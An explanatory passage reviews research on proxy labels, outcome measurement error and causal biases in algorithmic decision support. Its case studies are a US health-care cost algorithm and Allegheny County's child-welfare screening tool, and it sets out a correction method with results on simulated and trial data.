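# Zhiwei Steven Wu and colleagues on proxy labels and measurement error in human-algorithm decision-making

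## Why a recorded outcome can differ from what a decision is about

Algorithmic decision support uses a statistical model's predictions to inform decisions that a person makes or shares in. Hospitals use such predictions to choose patients for extra care, courts to judge whether a defendant is likely to offend again, and child-welfare agencies to decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Developers build the model from past cases and need a recorded outcome for each one. The records often lack the outcome that matters to the doctor, judge or social worker, so developers pick a recorded one that seems close enough.

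In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the target outcome (Y*), which matters to the decision-maker, from the proxy label (Y), which is recorded in its place. A hospital wants to know a patient's medical need but has records of the cost of past care. Cost understates need when a sick person cannot get to a doctor, because untreated illness produces few bills. A court wants to know about reoffending but has data on re-arrest. Offences that the police never detect lead to no arrest, and closer policing of one neighbourhood produces more arrests there for the same conduct. An employer who wants to predict job performance usually has managers' reviews, which reflect the managers' prejudices as well as the employees' work.

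In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) call a systematic difference between the proxy label and the target outcome "outcome measurement error". This error affects how people are evaluated as well as models, because research on how they decide together commonly treats the proxy label as "ground truth" and scores both against it. If the proxy is medical costs, a doctor who correctly identifies a very sick patient with low bills is scored as wrong, while a model that missed the patient is scored as right.

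The same four researchers wrote both papers and presented them in Chicago in June 2023 at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. All four were then at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Northwestern University's *Award-Winning Research Highlights Challenges and Opportunities for More Reliable Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Luke Guerdan was a PhD student in human-computer interaction and Amanda Coston a PhD student in machine learning and public policy. Kenneth Holstein was an assistant professor in the Human-Computer Interaction Institute, and Zhiwei Steven Wu an assistant professor in the Software and Societal Systems Department. The conference gave *Counterfactual Prediction* a best paper award. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2022) had presented an earlier version of that work, *Counterfactual Decision Support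 Under Treatment-Conditional Outcome Measurement Error*, at a NeurIPS machine-learning workshop. Guerdan is first author on all of these papers, and they present the group's views rather than Wu's in particular.

### One patient and two possible outcomes

Records are also harder to interpret because decisions change outcomes. For example, a hospital may have to decide whether to enrol a patient at risk of a heart attack in a care programme. Statisticians write the decision as T, with T = 1 for enrolment and T = 0 for no enrolment, and call it the treatment even when it isn't medical. The patient has two potential outcomes, one with the programme and one without it. Nobody can observe both, because the hospital makes only one decision.

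Guerdan and colleagues also apply this idea to the proxy label, so each decision has a true outcome and a recorded one. In their example, the hospital leaves the patient out of the programme.

| | Not enrolled (what happened) | Enrolled (what would have happened) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack (target outcome) | Yes | No |
| Diagnosis of heart attack (proxy label) | No | Yes |

The medical record holds only one of these four entries, the missing diagnosis at the lower left. A model built on such records would count the patient as someone who did well without the programme, when in fact the patient had a heart attack that the programme would have prevented. If the patient had been enrolled, the record would have been wrong in the opposite direction, showing a heart attack that never occurred. A doctor choosing whom to enrol needs both of the actual outcomes in the top row of the table, but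 the data contain only one of the two recorded diagnoses in the bottom row.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems buy software to find the patients who should get them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in October 2019. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted, and the patients' later health, which outside auditors of commercial software rarely get.

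Their data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. If their scores were above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary-care doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

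The auditors compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of recorded diagnoses may miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so the auditors also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At a given score, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. The auditors calculated from clinical trials and long-running studies that the difference in diabetes alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

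The algorithm looked fair when measured against cost, though. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the auditors suggest other causes, including transport, competing demands of work and child care, distrust of the medical system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap in spending, even an accurate forecast of cost would understate the needs of Black patients.

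To put a size on the harm, the auditors simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The paper's abstract describes this loosely as the percentage of Black patients who receive help. The figures are shares of the group above the threshold.)

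The auditors then built three models that differed only in their label, and looked at the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
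| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best and the others reasonably well, so a developer looking at overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which label to use. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first row of the table to the last.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors, who had a say over most enrolments, corrected a small part of the error, but this may overstate the doctors' effect. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, and the reported P value for that difference is 0.83. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

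The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the auditors and the company changed only the model's label, replacing it with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The programme is meant to help patients, but even a better label for need would not show who gains the most from it. Health systems assume that the neediest patients do. A patient's gain is the difference between two potential outcomes, with the programme and without it, and a forecast of need gives at most one of them. Enrolment may also alter the proxy. When Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed the audit's data, they found that cost misstates need differently for enrolled and unenrolled patients.

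### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Holstein and Wu had seen the problem firsthand before the 2023 papers, when they and a larger team co-wrote two studies of the office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that receives reports of child abuse and neglect. Workers there decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means opening an investigation of the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped them decide by using county records to compute a risk score from 1 to 20.

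The first version of the tool contained two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Workers saw the higher of the two scores. The top scores on the foster-care model triggered a "mandatory" screen-in, which a supervisor could override by documenting the reasons.

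Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared what workers did between August 2016 and May 2018 with what the tool would have done by itself. The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the researchers assumed that it would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more. Two days before the conference paper's official date, the county sent them a corrected dataset. They reran every analysis and reported both sets of results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

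| | First published | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black and white children screened in | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Tool alone: gap | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool: Black and white children screened in | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Workers with the tool: gap | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy of workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

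The finding on race held after the correction. It concerns the gap that the tool would have produced alone, not a fall over time. In the corrected data, the gap barely changed after the tool arrived. Before then, workers had screened in 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. A gap does not by itself show that decisions were wrong, because children in one group may face greater danger. Cheng and colleagues leave the task of separating warranted differences from unwarranted ones to later work.

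*Better Together?* (2025), a later field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to the algorithm's score reduced unwarranted racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. Both results can be true, since a score may make workers' judgment more consistent in some cases while workers correct the score in others.

The tool had led the workers by 4.5 points in accuracy but now trailed them by 2, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. The comparison would be doubtful even with perfect data. The researchers counted a screen-in as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or if someone reported the child again within two months, and a screen-out as correct if neither happened. But the workers were not trying to predict either event, and where they disagreed with the tool, the records cover only what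 followed from the workers' choice.

That last point comes from two visits to the office in the summer of 2021, which both studies draw on. The researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) report a total of about 37.5 hours, in which call screeners took 32 calls and two supervisors made 14 decisions with the tool. The sample is small and comes from one office, and the two papers quote some of the same remarks, so they amount to one body of interview evidence. But the researchers could compare what workers said with what they did. For example, one call screener who claimed never to have changed a recommendation because of the score did so in front of an observer.

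Workers said they look for signs of immediate danger, such as an empty fridge, a parent using drugs, or a small child who is often alone. A two-year forecast seemed irrelevant to several of them. They also distrusted the events the tool predicted. A second report may have nothing to do with the first, and some callers report each other out of spite. One worker described quarrels between parents: "I call on you. You call on me." Such reports count as re-referrals, and past referrals also raise the score. The tool's designers also saw problems with re-referral and dropped it as a prediction target in 2018.

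Workers also objected to the remaining target, foster care. Two said children often enter care without any concern about abuse, such as after a conflict with a parent, though the researchers did not check how common this is. Another said many families with real safety problems are never close to having a child removed.

The county's designers chose the two-year horizon on purpose, to make workers consider slower dangers they might overlook during an urgent phone call. Some workers accepted that reasoning, and all four supervisors said that the score helped when they were unsure. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which children with higher scores on the tool's second version had more hospital stays for injuries, which suggests that the score tracks some real harm. But the score is a useful complement to workers' judgment only if they know how to combine the two, and Kawakami and colleagues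 found workers confused about how to do so. The office had told them little about how the tool worked, partly to stop them from gaming it. Some also felt pressure to follow the score. An internal analytics team discussed their overrides at monthly meetings, and several workers admitted that they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgment.

One call screener said that the risk of removal within two years goes up whenever the agency gets involved, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children." Making the two-year horizon longer or shorter would not address this objection. If the screener is right, a decision to investigate helps cause the outcome that the score predicts, and the removal then enters the records as evidence that the family was high-risk all along.

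## The causal diagram and five ways a label can mislead

The call screener's objection is that an investigation makes removal, the outcome the score predicts, more likely. Guerdan and colleagues give developers a way to write down causal claims like this one in a diagram before they train a model. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that this influence doesn't exist.

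The researchers started from documented cases in courts, hospitals, hiring and child welfare. They drew diagrams that might fit all the cases, searched for counterexamples, and discussed the drafts with people from other disciplines. The resulting diagram is a template, so a developer has to decide which arrows apply to a particular task. Those arrows determine which biases can affect the label.

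### The nodes and arrows

X stands for the features the model uses, such as a patient's medical records. Z stands for relevant information that the model lacks but a person may have, such as a new test result. D is the decision, which corresponds to T in the heart-attack example. It combines a human judgment (D_H) with an algorithm's prediction (D_A). In some systems, a person reads the prediction and then decides. Others merge the two with a formula, or send certain cases to the person and the rest to the model. Y* is again the target outcome, and Y is the proxy label.

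Arrows run from X to both the human judgment and the prediction, but from Z only to the human judgment. An arrow from Y* to Y means that the true outcome affects the recorded one. Arrows also run from D to Y* and Y, because a decision can change the true outcome, the recorded one, or both. For example, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can improve the patient's health while raising costs. A model that treats cost as need would then rate the patient as needier even though their health had improved.

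The lines between the features and the outcomes have no fixed direction. For example, smoking contributes to heart disease, while heart disease contributes to abnormal test results. The developer picks the direction that fits, as long as the arrows don't form a loop.

Guerdan and colleagues discuss two tasks that show how much the diagram can vary. One is child-welfare screening. The other comes from a 2019 experiment in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues had people count jellybeans with an algorithm's help and tested whether delaying the advice improved their answers.

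| Part of the diagram | Child-welfare screening | Counting jellybeans |
|---|---|---|
| X: features the model uses | County records on the family | The visible jellybeans |
| Z: context only the person has | What the caller says on the phone | Little or nothing |
| D: decision | Whether to investigate, with a risk score as advice | An estimate, with the algorithm's estimate as advice |
| Y*: target outcome | Harm to the child | The true number |
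| Y: proxy label | Foster care or a second report | The recorded number, which is almost certainly right |
| Arrow from D to the outcomes | Yes: an investigation can protect a child or lead to removal | No: a guess does not change the number |

### Whether the decision changes the outcome

The last row of the table divides all the tasks that the diagram covers into two groups. Estimating the nutrients in a meal and judging whether an online comment is toxic belong with the jellybean task, because the decision doesn't change the right answer. Medical treatment, bail, loans and hiring belong with child welfare, because the decision can change the outcome.

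When the decision changes the outcome, a developer has to choose which potential outcome to predict. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two policies. Under "selective intervention", an organisation gives resources to people who are at high risk without them, such as tutoring for students likely to fail. It needs the chance of a bad outcome if it does nothing, P(Y*(0) = 1 | X). Under "selective opportunity", an organisation grants something like a loan or release on bail to people unlikely to default or reoffend. It needs the chance of a bad outcome if it says yes, P(Y*(1) = 1 | X). A standard model instead estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the rate of the recorded outcome among similar past cases, whatever decision each received.

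As with the care programme, the people at highest risk may not be the ones who gain most from help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) give an example from US unemployment insurance in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper that Guerdan and Coston co-authored. A programme scored claimants from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. An evaluation found that the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Liu and colleagues accept that an agency may still have moral reasons to put the worst-off first, but the agency should not assume that this is also the most effective use of its places.

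### The five biases

Guerdan and colleagues use "target variable bias" to cover five problems. One of them, outcome measurement error, can arise in any task. The other four require an arrow from the decision to the outcomes in the causal diagram, so they cannot arise when the task is to count jellybeans, because the decision does not change the number of jellybeans.

Outcome measurement error comes from the arrow between Y* and Y, and its harm depends on the pattern of the errors. Random noise is the mildest case, since a model can still be right on average. If false negatives are more common than false positives in the proxy, or the reverse, a model trained for accuracy will give biased estimates of the target outcome. Errors can also vary with the features of the case. For example, medical cost understated the needs of Black patients more than those of White patients.

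Intervention effects come from the arrows that run from D to Y* and Y. Suppose a group of similar patients has a 60% risk of a heart attack without a care programme and a 20% risk with it, and the hospital enrolled a random three quarters of them. Their recorded rate will be 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%, even if every diagnosis is correct. A model trained on these records would rank them below patients whose risk is 40% with or without the programme, and the hospital would then pass over the people the programme helps. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case in which a hospital model rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others, because doctors were more likely to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment.

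Guerdan and colleagues trace the habit of ignoring these arrows to an influential 2015 paper on "prediction policy problems" by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others. Its standard example is a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. That person needs only a weather forecast, because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain.

The same arrows also produce selective labels, where some decisions leave no outcome to record. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. In Allegheny County, foster-care outcomes exist mainly for children whose families the county investigated, although the tool's developers wanted to measure the danger to a child before the county stepped in. Organisations can occasionally avoid the problem by making some decisions at random. The US tax authority has audited a random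 sample of taxpayers, which yields outcomes for people it would not normally have chosen.

Without such randomness, missing outcomes usually come with selection bias, which the arrows from X or Z to D produce. Judges release some groups more often than others, so the data on what happens after release overrepresent those groups. Models that predict re-arrest perform worse for groups that judges historically denied bail. Policy changes can also change the skew. Liu and colleagues cite a New York validation study in which the average risk of released defendants rose after a bail reform led courts to release many more people.

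If past decisions depended only on recorded features, an analyst could still compare similar cases that received different decisions. Confounding, which occurs when Z influences both the decision and the outcome, makes that comparison misleading. For example, a call screener may hear that a parent is using drugs and open an investigation for that reason, while the county's records don't mention the drug use. Among families with identical records, the investigated ones were then in more trouble from the start, so the investigations will look more harmful or less effective than they were. Standard methods of causal inference cannot fully correct this because they can adjust only for what someone recorded.

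### Information that only the person has

Z can therefore damage the training data, but in tasks where decisions don't affect the outcome, it is a reason to pair a person with a model. Holstein and other colleagues tested this with house prices. They showed participants eight facts about each house, trained the model on only five of them, and varied how they prompted participants to think about the information the model lacked. Participants could use the other three facts to correct the model's estimate. The sale prices remain sound as training data because participants' guesses didn't affect them.

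Guerdan and colleagues present this as a threat in one setting and an opportunity in the other, which is a little too simple. A call screener who hears about an empty fridge can still make a better decision than the score alone would support. Problems arise later, when developers train a model on the results of such calls or researchers use those results to evaluate the screener.

### What experiments had tested

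Guerdan and colleagues also used the diagram to check which of these problems researchers had studied in experiments with human participants. They started with a survey by Vivian Lai and colleagues of more than 100 experiments published between 2018 and 2021, added studies from 2022 and recent preprints, and left out studies focused on language processing. In 66 of the 72 remaining studies (about 92%), the experimenters changed something about how people and algorithms decide together, for example by adding an explanation. They treated the recorded label as correct, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes.

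The six exceptions were:

- two studies of house prices, in which people had information that the model lacked
- one on disagreement over which online comments are toxic, a form of measurement error
- one on selection bias in hiring
- two on judges, who weigh a defendant's liberty and other concerns as well as risk.

The two studies of judges involve a node, Q, that is not in the main diagram, so only four of the 72 studies tested one of the diagram's neglected parts. None manipulated intervention effects or examined several biases at once.

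All three assumptions are close to true for jellybeans, so an experiment counted in the 92% is not necessarily a bad one. But the assumptions are much less safe in some of the field's best-known work. In a 2015 study that popularised the term "algorithm aversion", Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to act as admissions officers for a business school. Participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. However, a school has grades and job outcomes only for the students it admitted, and "success" can mean more than the average of a few measures.

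Guerdan and colleagues knew of no experiment that separated justified distrust of a model trained to predict the wrong outcome from a general dislike of algorithms. When managers press workers to follow a model's score more often, they assume they know which of the two explains the workers' reluctance.

The count includes only studies and preprints available when the paper came out in 2023, so it omits later work such as the 2025 field experiment in child protection. Field trials can also fill part of this gap, because the decisions made in them have real effects. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial shows that the advising programme as a whole worked, but not how much of the gain came from the predictions. In an older pilot with job-seekers, researchers randomised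 which caseworkers could use a tool that recommended programmes by their estimated effect, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it.

### Limits of scope

The diagram applies to models that learn from labelled examples to predict a future event, a human rating or a fact. Guerdan and colleagues exclude generative models, which produce text or images, and sequential decisions, in which one choice affects later ones.

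Excluding sequential decisions is a serious limitation in child welfare. If an investigation leads to a removal, and the removal then raises the family's next score, the arrows form a loop, which the diagram does not allow. The diagram can represent the call screener's complaint for a single report, but not how the effect may build up over years. Excluding generative models may matter less in principle. Liu and colleagues maintain that their own framework, which follows a prediction through to the decision and the outcome, holds whatever kind of model produces the prediction.

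### The objection that such systems lack legitimacy

Wang and colleagues doubt that organisations should use most of these systems. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and then make decisions about those people. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks in which decisions change outcomes are of this kind. On their project's website, Wang and colleagues argue that any application of predictive optimization is "illegitimate by default" unless its developer can justify it.

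They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight in depth, including the Allegheny tool and a commercial product that predicts health-care costs. They checked each of the eight for seven flaws and found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every example. Partial evidence can come from a similar product or the researchers' own reasoning. They also chose the eight partly because the stakes were high. The result is a strong warning, but it does not establish how common the flaws are among predictive systems in general. The 20-point racial gap they report for the Allegheny tool is also out of date, because it comes from data that the county later corrected.

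Three of the seven flaws overlap with the diagram: ignoring the effects of decisions, predicting a poor proxy, and training on a population unlike the one the system will face. Developers can use the framework to look for these flaws, and the group's correction method addresses some of them. Wang and colleagues list causal inference among the possible remedies, but add that it needs extra assumptions or new data, often specific to one setting. This undercuts the promise of a product that works anywhere.

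The diagram does not address the other four problems. Social outcomes may be too hard to predict. A model with two features performed about as well as COMPAS, a tool for assessing defendants that had access to 137 features. Common measures of fairness conflict when groups have different underlying rates of the outcome. People may game the inputs, and they often cannot contest the result. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud with the help of an algorithm, and the government resigned over it. Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives such as lotteries among qualified applicants, or simple public categories like those used to decide who got the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States.

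How widely the objection applies depends partly on how often a prediction alone is enough. Wang and colleagues said they had found no real problem like the umbrella example. All four later co-authored the working paper by Liu and colleagues, in which they accept that prediction is enough when a single action would improve the outcome for everyone. Wang and colleagues also softened their own thesis, calling predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in the draft but writing in the abstract of the 2024 journal version that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms".

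That wording fits their argument better. They adopt no particular theory of legitimacy and require only that a system meet its stated goals of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises the wider literature for relying on underdeveloped ideas of legitimacy. It separates whether a system should have power over people from how fairly it uses that power, and puts the first question before the second.

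Guerdan's co-authors had already taken up part of this challenge in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), by Coston, Kawakami, Holstein and others. The paper turns problems of measurement and data into questions that an organisation should discuss before it builds anything, including whether the prediction task is legitimate. Some of those questions have no statistical answer. The diagram puts a child-welfare investigation in the same class as tutoring, because both go to people at high risk. But a family may experience the investigation as a threat, and Wang and colleagues hold decisions that impose burdens to a higher standard than those that offer opportunities, especially when the person has no choice about who decides. A better label would give the county better information about the danger to a child, but the county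 would still have to justify using a score to decide which parents to investigate.

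## Correcting a prediction for label error, the effect of decisions and past selection

If an organisation decides that using a score is justified, its developers face all the biases in the causal diagram at once. The health-care audit shows why correcting them one at a time may not work. Obermeyer and colleagues had compared cost with illness without separating patients enrolled in the hospital's care programme from the rest. Guerdan and colleagues separated the two groups, using an artificial copy of the records that the auditors had released and that preserves the main statistical patterns of the originals. They divided both cost and the number of chronic conditions into "high" and "low" at the 55th percentile, and counted how often patients' cost level did not match their level of need.

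| Patients | Number | Share of low-need patients with high costs (α) | Share of high-need patients with low costs (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

One explanation is that closer medical supervision adds to patients' bills, so enrolled patients have higher costs whatever their health. But the hospital chose patients partly by their predicted cost, so those it enrolled might have had higher bills than equally sick patients even without the programme. Guerdan and colleagues accept that unrecorded factors could explain the gap. They do not dispute the audit's findings on race, because the auditors had checked whether the programme affected Black and White patients differently and found no sign that it did.

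Whatever its cause, a gap this large would mislead anyone who used cost to judge the programme. Suppose that half of a group of patients have high need whether or not the hospital enrols them. At the error rates in the table, cost would label 49% of the group as high-need without enrolment and about 76% with it, so the programme would seem to make people sicker.

### The error model

Guerdan and colleagues write η*_t(x) for the true risk of a person with features x under decision t, and η_t(x) for the chance that the proxy label is positive. They link the two with one equation:

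η_t(x) = (1 − β_t) · η*_t(x) + α_t · (1 − η*_t(x))

The first term covers people correctly recorded as ill, and the second covers healthy people wrongly recorded as ill. Each decision has its own α and β, which earlier models of label error did not allow.

In an invented example where α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, a true risk of 0.5 appears in the records as 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40. Anyone who knows the two rates can reverse this by subtracting α and dividing by 1 − α − β, which gives (0.40 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.5.

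The equation doesn't change how people under the same decision rank by risk, provided α + β is below 1. A hospital that only wanted to rank patients by their risk without the programme would gain nothing from the correction, at least with unlimited data. A hospital would need the correction to compare a risk with a fixed threshold, or to compare risks under two decisions. Dividing by 1 − α − β also magnifies errors. For the unenrolled patients in the audit data, this divisor is only 0.24, so an error of one percentage point in the estimated proxy risk becomes about four points in the corrected risk.

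The method rests on four assumptions:

- Under a given decision, α and β are the same for everyone.
- The recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision actually taken.
- No unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcomes.
- Every kind of case had some chance of receiving each decision.

Guerdan and colleagues think the last of these is often reasonable, because organisations usually handle obvious cases separately and ask for predictions only when they are unsure. They are more worried about confounding, and they concede that error rates often vary between people.

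### Two corrections during training

A model learns by minimising a "loss", a penalty for predictions that don't match the labels. Let ℓ(f, 1) be the penalty for prediction f when the label is positive, and ℓ(f, 0) the penalty when it is negative. In 2013, Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues showed how to replace these with a "surrogate loss" that allows for wrong labels. Guerdan and colleagues apply it separately to each decision:

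- Positive label: [(1 − α) · ℓ(f, 1) − β · ℓ(f, 0)] / (1 − α − β)
- Negative label: [(1 − β) · ℓ(f, 0) − α · ℓ(f, 1)] / (1 − α − β)

With the invented rates, the penalty for a positive label becomes 1.5 · ℓ(f, 1) − 0.5 · ℓ(f, 0), and the penalty for a negative label becomes roughly 1.17 · ℓ(f, 0) − 0.17 · ℓ(f, 1). People who had a heart attack have a positive label 70% of the time and a negative one 30% of the time. Averaging the two penalties in those proportions gives exactly ℓ(f, 1), the penalty that a correct label would have produced. For people who had no heart attack, the average is likewise ℓ(f, 0).

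This fixes the labels but not the selection bias. Guerdan and colleagues therefore weight each case by p(T = t) / p(T = t | x), the overall share of people who received the decision divided by the share among people with the same features. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of older and younger patients, and enrols 80% of the older ones and 20% of the younger ones. Each older enrolled patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each younger one a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so the two age groups have equal total weight, as they do in the hospital.

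Weighting alone would leave the label errors in place, and the surrogate loss alone would fit the model to the wrong mix of people. Guerdan and colleagues prove that combining them gives, on average, the same loss as using true outcomes for the whole population, if the four assumptions hold and the error rates are known. In practice, a developer has to estimate the error rates and the weights. The basic procedure splits the data into three parts and uses the first to estimate α and β, the second to estimate the chance of each decision, and the third to train the final model.

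### Where the error rates come from

A developer cannot work out α and β from the data alone, since nobody recorded the target outcome. The equation has two unknowns for each decision, so the developer needs two pieces of outside knowledge. Guerdan and colleagues call these anchor assumptions and offer three kinds.

| Anchor | What the developer assumes about the true risk | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
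| Min | Someone has a risk of 0 | The lowest proxy risk equals α |
| Max | Someone has a risk of 1 | The highest proxy risk equals 1 − β |
| Base rate | The average risk is known | An equation linking α and β |

Any two of the three anchors are enough. A developer who already knows one of the error rates needs only one anchor, but it must add new information, so knowing α and using the min anchor is not enough. For medical conditions, a very accurate test might justify the min anchor and a biopsy the max anchor. Base rates can come from research on how many heart attacks go undiagnosed, or from crime surveys. However, the base rate has to describe what would happen if everyone received the decision in question, which a survey of only those who received it may not show.

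Correcting with a wrong anchor can make a prediction less accurate. In the invented example, suppose the highest true risk is 0.85, which appears in the records as 0.61. A developer who assumes that this person's true risk is 1 will estimate β as 0.39 instead of 0.3. The patient whose true risk is 0.5 then gets a "corrected" risk of 0.3 / 0.51 = 0.59, which is almost as far from the truth as the uncorrected 0.40. For someone with a true risk of 0.25, the two kinds of error cancel, so the uncorrected figure was exactly right and the correction raises it to 0.29.

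### The test on simulated data

Guerdan and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they could see both potential outcomes. Each case had a single feature, and the chance of treatment rose with it from 15% to 85%. The task was to predict the outcome without treatment. They added errors to the untreated labels in five combinations, and designed the risks so that the min and max anchors were both true. The table gives accuracy with 60,000 samples, averaged over ten runs.

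| α and β | Correct labels, decisions ignored | Decisions modelled, label error ignored | Full method, estimated error rates | Full method, known error rates | Oracle trained on the true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 and 0.4 | 61.6% | 51.4% | 69.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 61.0% | 68.2% | 66.0% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 60.5% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 61.0% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 74.3% | 76.8% |
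| 0.4 and 0.0 | 60.5% | 61.9% | 64.6% | 75.0% | 76.9% |

With known error rates, the method's accuracy is within about five points of the oracle's in every setting. Weighting adds roughly five to seven points. The second column supports modelling decisions, because even with perfect labels, a model that mixes treated and untreated people is only about 61% accurate.

Having to estimate the error rates lowers performance by 5 to 10 points. In two of the five settings the full method then does worse than the simpler model that ignores label error, and weighting no longer gives a consistent gain. This is discouraging, since both anchors were true by design. Estimating α and β from the lowest and highest points of a fitted curve is fragile, because small errors in the curve do the most harm there. Guerdan and colleagues reported in the abstract of their 2022 workshop paper that the method "retains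 performance given moderate bias in error parameter estimates", but the later table supports a weaker claim.

The simpler model's best result, 75.1%, partly reflects the choice of accuracy as the measure. Accuracy depends only on whether a prediction falls on the correct side of 50%. When α and β are equal, a true risk of 50% still appears as 50%, so the errors pull other risks towards 50% without moving any across it. A doctor who needed the size of the risk would still get a wrong number.

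### Tests on two sets of trial data

The next tests used data on real people. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes (the paper mostly calls it "Medicare"). Guerdan and colleagues used data on 12,994 people from single-person households, treated winning the lottery as the decision, and predicted whether a person would be diagnosed with a chronic condition within a year. The second dataset, JOBS, covers a job-retraining programme, with unemployment as the outcome. It combines 722 people from a randomised trial with 2,490 from the general population, who had higher incomes and more education.

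In both cases the researchers treated the recorded outcome as the truth and randomly flipped some untreated people's labels. They also skewed the training data, for example by removing Oregon lottery winners with incomes above the poverty line. This let them control the size of the errors, but artificial flips are simpler than the errors in real records.

The researchers could observe only one of each person's two potential outcomes, so they scored each model on its estimate of the programme's average effect. Winning the lottery raised diagnoses by 1.5 percentage points, and retraining cut unemployment by 7.7 points. When the error rates were known, the method did about as well as a model trained on the unflipped labels. Models that ignored the decision did poorly on the retraining data. They scored well in Oregon, but only because they predict an effect near zero and the true effect there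 was small.

Weighting did not help in either dataset. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that their neural networks were flexible enough to learn the risks despite the skew. If so, weighting matters most when a model is too simple, or has too little data, to fit every kind of person well.

The choice of anchors mattered much more. The method worked well with the min and base-rate anchors and badly with any pair that included the max anchor, because nobody was certain to receive a diagnosis. In a model trained on the true Oregon labels, the lowest predicted risks were practically zero, but the highest were 0.85 without the lottery win and 0.81 with it. The max anchor failed in the retraining data too. The researchers could check this only because they had the true labels, and they had taken the base rate from the same data. An agency with only a proxy label would need outside evidence for both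 anchors.

### Errors that differ between people

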